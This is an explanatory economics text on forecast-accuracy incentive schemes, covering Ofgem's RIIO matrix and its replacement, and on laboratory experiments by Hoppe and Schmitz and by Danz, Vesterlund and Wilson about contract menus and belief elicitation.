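A company that will spend 110 does best by forecasting 110. It then receives 2.375 at the outset and bears 47.5% of its overrun of 10, or 4.75, so it loses 2.375 (2.38 in the table). Any other forecast would lose it more. In every row from 100 to 140, the company likewise does best by forecasting what it will spend.

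The rule that companies actually faced was harder to read than the table but gave the same result. Ofgem set each company's spending allowance at three-quarters of Ofgem's baseline plus a quarter of the company's forecast, so a company that forecast 140 against a baseline of 100 got an allowance of 110. Ofgem then lowered the company's upfront payment by 4, exactly what the extra allowance was worth to a company with a 40% share. Because the higher allowance still looked like a reward for high forecasts, Ofgem later proposed dropping the rule to avoid confusion.

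### A small penalty and a valuable baseline

The incentive to be accurate was weak. A company that will spend 110 loses only 0.12 by forecasting 120 instead of 110. The published figures fit a formula in which a forecast that is wrong by d points costs the company d²/800, so an error of 5 points costs 0.03 and an error of 20 points costs 0.5.

The baseline matters much more than the company's forecast, because the company bears about half of any difference between its spending and the baseline. If Ofgem raises the baseline from 100 to 101, a company that spends 110 gains about 0.5, as much as it would lose by overstating its forecast by 20 points.

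The matrix makes honesty the best choice only if the forecast doesn't affect the baseline. Suppose Ofgem raises its baseline by a twentieth of any increase in the forecast. A company that will spend 110 and forecasts 120 then gets a baseline of 100.5. It gains 0.25 from the higher baseline and loses 0.125 for inaccuracy, so exaggerating is profitable. The most profitable exaggeration is about 10 points, and it would be about 20 if the baseline rose by a tenth of the increase.

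This failure can occur even when the menu is well designed. The incentive constraints hold for every fixed baseline, but a company that can influence the baseline faces a different rule from the one in the matrix, and honesty isn't its best choice under that rule. A regulator with little independent information about costs may find it hard to ignore what the companies tell it. One aim of Ofgem's proposed redesign was to reduce the influence of companies' forecasts on the scheme.

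A steeper matrix reduces exaggeration but doesn't eliminate it. In an illustrative version by Ofgem, the company's share ranges from 80% for a forecast of 70 to 20% for a forecast of 130. This makes the penalty for an inaccurate forecast four times as large, so a company that spends 110 loses 0.5 by forecasting 120. If the baseline rises by a twentieth of any exaggeration, the most profitable exaggeration falls from about 10 points to about 2.

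The gas distribution companies had an even flatter matrix than the transmission companies. By Ofgem's figures, a company with a baseline of £100 million that forecast £105 million and spent £85 million earned £12.1 million, only £0.3 million less than it would have earned with an accurate forecast. Under the steeper version, the difference would have been £2 million.

### Forecasts that came in high

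By 2018 Ofgem could compare the companies' forecasts with what they expected to have spent by the end of the price control, as reported in their 2016/17 returns. Its chart appears to show that the forecasts exceeded expected spending by about 22% in gas distribution, 20% in electricity transmission, 10% in electricity distribution and 3% in gas transmission.

Ofgem fast-tracked some companies, which meant it rewarded those with the best business plans and could settle their price controls early. These companies seem to have forecast their costs more accurately, with forecasts about 14% too high in electricity transmission, against 23% for the other companies, and 1% too high in electricity distribution, against 14%. This doesn't show that the prospect of fast-tracking made anyone more honest, because Ofgem chose these companies partly for their lean plans.

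Ofgem acknowledged that part of the gap could reflect real efficiencies. The companies may have found savings they had not foreseen, and the scheme was supposed to encourage savings as well as accurate forecasts. But a company that already planned to cut its costs should have included the cuts in its forecast. Because the penalty grows with the square of the error, a company that is unsure of its costs minimises its expected penalty by forecasting their average, so errors should roughly cancel out over time.

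Ofgem reported in its *Decision* (2018) on the framework for the next price controls that companies had systematically forecast more than they spent over successive price controls. Unexpectedly low prices could explain this in one period, but luck is a less likely explanation for several in a row. Caution could explain some of the gap, since a higher forecast lowers the company's share of any overrun. But the reduction is small, at 2.5 percentage points for every ten points added to the forecast.

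Nearly all the network companies wanted to keep the incentive. They argued that Ofgem's assessment ignored specific factors that had pushed forecasts above costs, and suggested simplifying the matrix, strengthening its rewards and publishing it before companies submitted their plans. A company can't respond to the matrix's incentives if it makes its forecast before seeing the matrix. Two companies preferred a fixed share for everyone.

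Other stakeholders agreed with Ofgem that the scheme was ineffective, and some thought it too generous. Under the transmission matrix, an honest company could overspend the baseline by about 5% before it lost any money. One respondent feared that a stronger scheme would discourage companies from spending less than they had forecast. Lower spending earns a company more in every column of the matrix, so this concern is overstated, but a company with a high forecast keeps less of each saving.

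A menu on which honesty was the best choice did not produce accurate forecasts. Nobody outside the companies knows what they truly expected to spend, so the evidence can't show how much they exaggerated. The small penalties and the value of a higher baseline could each explain the inaccuracy, and the data don't distinguish between the two explanations.

### What replaced the matrix

In September 2018, Ofgem considered three options, including the steeper matrix and a scheme from Ofwat, the water regulator. Ofwat's scheme made no upfront payment and gave companies better terms for lower forecasts. A company whose forecast matched the baseline would keep half of any saving and bear half of any overrun, while one whose forecast was 10% above the baseline would keep 40% of a saving and bear 60% of an overrun.

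Ofwat's scheme doesn't reward accuracy. A company that spends 90 against a baseline of 100 earns 5 if it forecast 100, 6 if it forecast 90 and 6.5 if it forecast 80, so it does better by forecasting less than it expects to spend. A company that spends 110 loses 5 if it forecast 100 or less, and 6 if it forecast 110. Ofgem described the aim as ambition rather than accuracy. The scheme pushes forecasts down, which could offset the companies' interest in a higher baseline. But Ofgem wondered whether companies would submit low forecasts if they thought the regulator might use them to cut their allowances.

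The third option barely relied on the forecast as a signal. Ofgem would sort a company's costs into those it could estimate independently and those it could not, and give the company a larger share of savings and overruns if more of its costs were in the first group. In Ofgem's example, a company has costs of 600 that Ofgem can estimate and 400 that it cannot. Its share is 50% on the first group and zero on the second, which makes 30% overall. The company would no longer pick from a menu, but it could still influence which costs Ofgem put in each group.

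Alongside these options, Ofgem proposed a separate incentive for good business plans, with a shared pot of rewards for the best and fixed penalties for the worst. It also planned to rely less on forecasts by linking allowances to price indices, adjusting them when the volume of work changed, and putting some large projects out to competition.

Ofgem had fewer ways to check one company against another. Gas transmission had a single company, and one company owned more than 70% of the electricity transmission assets by value. Ofgem therefore ruled out early settlement in the transmission sectors and in gas distribution, because early settlement depends on several companies competing to submit the best plan.

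The controls that began in 2021 used a blended share like the third option, and separate rewards and penalties for business plans. Ofgem kept a revised business plan incentive in the RIIO-3 controls, which it settled in December 2025.

### Do sellers offer menus, and do buyers choose as intended?

In a laboratory, researchers can assign the types, so they know when someone has chosen the wrong contract. Hoppe and Schmitz (2013), in *Do Sellers Offer Menus of Contracts to Separate Buyer Types?*, ran such an experiment with 954 students in Cologne. Each student played one round. In the main version, a seller made one offer to a buyer whose type only the buyer knew.

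The seller could sell the buyer one of two goods, A or B, which cost nothing to supply. Half the buyers were high types, who valued A at 100 and B at 40. The others were low types, who valued A at 40 and B at 30. The seller's best menu offers A at 90 and B at 30, which earns 60 on average. The high type gains 10 from either good and, by the usual convention, takes A. Offering only A earns at most 50.

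Of the 104 sellers, 74 offered a menu, and 66 of those menus gave each type a reason to choose the good meant for it. In a second version, low types valued A at 70, so in theory it was best to sell A to everyone at 70, and fewer sellers offered a menu (34 of 92).

However, the sellers asked for much less than the theory predicts, on average about 58 for A and about 23 for B. Of the 35 high types who saw a menu, 28 bought A and 7 bought B. Of the 39 low types, 25 bought B, 3 bought A and 11 refused both. The menu itself does not seem to have caused the refusals, because low types refused about as often (28%) when the seller knew their type. People often turn down a deal that gives the other side nearly all the gain.

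Hoppe and Schmitz tested this explanation by replacing the buyers with a computer that always took the most profitable option. About the same share of sellers offered menus (72 of 96), but at higher prices, and 33 of them set prices within 2 of the theoretical best, compared with only one seller who had a human buyer. Evidently, many sellers could find the best menu, but those with human buyers lowered their prices because they expected people to refuse it.

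The lower prices also made the choice easier. Under the theoretical menu, a high type gains the same from A and B. With the average prices, it gained about 25 more from A, worth roughly €3, so the sellers were in effect paying high types to choose A.

### When people know the right answer

Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested a rule that economists widely use to elicit people's beliefs. The experimenter randomly picks a red or a blue urn and tells the participant the chance that it is red. The participant then reports a chance q that the urn is red, and wins $8 with probability 1 − (1 − q)² if it is red or 1 − q² if it is blue. Each report therefore selects a pair of lotteries from a menu.

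If the true chance is π, the participant's overall chance of winning is

1 − π(1 − π) − (q − π)²,

which is largest when q = π. With a true chance of 80%, an honest report wins 84% of the time, a report of 70% wins 83% of the time, and a report of 60% wins 80% of the time. As in Ofgem's matrix, the penalty grows with the square of the error, so small errors cost almost nothing. Understating the chance by ten points costs 8 cents on average.

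Danz and colleagues varied what they told participants about the rule. About 60 students saw each version, and each student faced ten pairs of urns. All students were told that an accurate report gives the best chance of winning. For the first report in each round, students only needed to repeat the chance they had been given. The table shows how often they reported a different number.

| What students learned about the rule | False reports | False reports when the true chance was not 50% |
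|---|---|---|
| The chance of winning for each possible report | 41.5% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 39.8% |
| A description without numbers | 24.5% | 27.8% |
| Only that accuracy gives the best chance | 21.7% | 20.3% |

Students who saw the incentives in detail lied about twice as often as those who knew only that accuracy was best. In the first group, 15% reported truthfully in all ten rounds, compared with 50% in the second. In another version that revealed the incentives gradually through feedback, false reports rose from 22% in the first two rounds to 34% in the last two.

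The false reports tended towards 50%. A student who reports 50% wins three-quarters of the time whichever urn it is, and some students said afterwards that they had chosen this on purpose. Someone who knows that red has an 80% chance can report 70%, which lowers their chance of winning by 5 percentage points if it is red and raises it by 15 if it is not. This lowers the overall chance of winning, but people who find the two lotteries hard to combine, or who want a reasonable chance in either case, may still prefer it. The students' general attitude to risk did not predict who would shift their reports towards 50%.

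Danz and colleagues then removed the question about beliefs and asked 162 people to choose among eleven pairs of lotteries, knowing the chance that each colour would count. Most did not choose the pair with the best overall chance of winning. When red had a 20% chance, half chose a pair closer to the middle than the best one.

These errors can mislead anyone who relies on the reports. In a further experiment with 142 students, when participants did not see the details of the rule, men rated their chance of coming first in an arithmetic contest about 15 percentage points higher than women did. When participants saw the details, the difference was 4 points and could have been due to chance. A researcher who used only the reports made with the details visible would have concluded that men and women were about equally confident.

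Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa confirmed the bias towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* by reanalysing the original data, without running the experiment again. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) review many such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and conclude that the most popular ways of eliciting beliefs discourage truthful answers. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon compared two of these methods online with simply asking people, without rewarding accuracy. According to 190researchblog's *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the methods with better incentives in theory did not always produce better data.

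Network companies may be less easily confused than the students, because they have analysts and far more money at stake than the $8 a student could win. But the students had nothing to gain by misleading the experimenter, and many still gave false reports when the rule made honesty only slightly better than lying.

Danz and colleagues suggest asking for less precise information, with a larger reward for getting it right. If a researcher only needs to know whether someone thinks an event has more than a 30% chance, it may be better to ask that than an exact figure. With fewer and more widely spaced options, a wrong choice can lower people's reward enough for them to notice.
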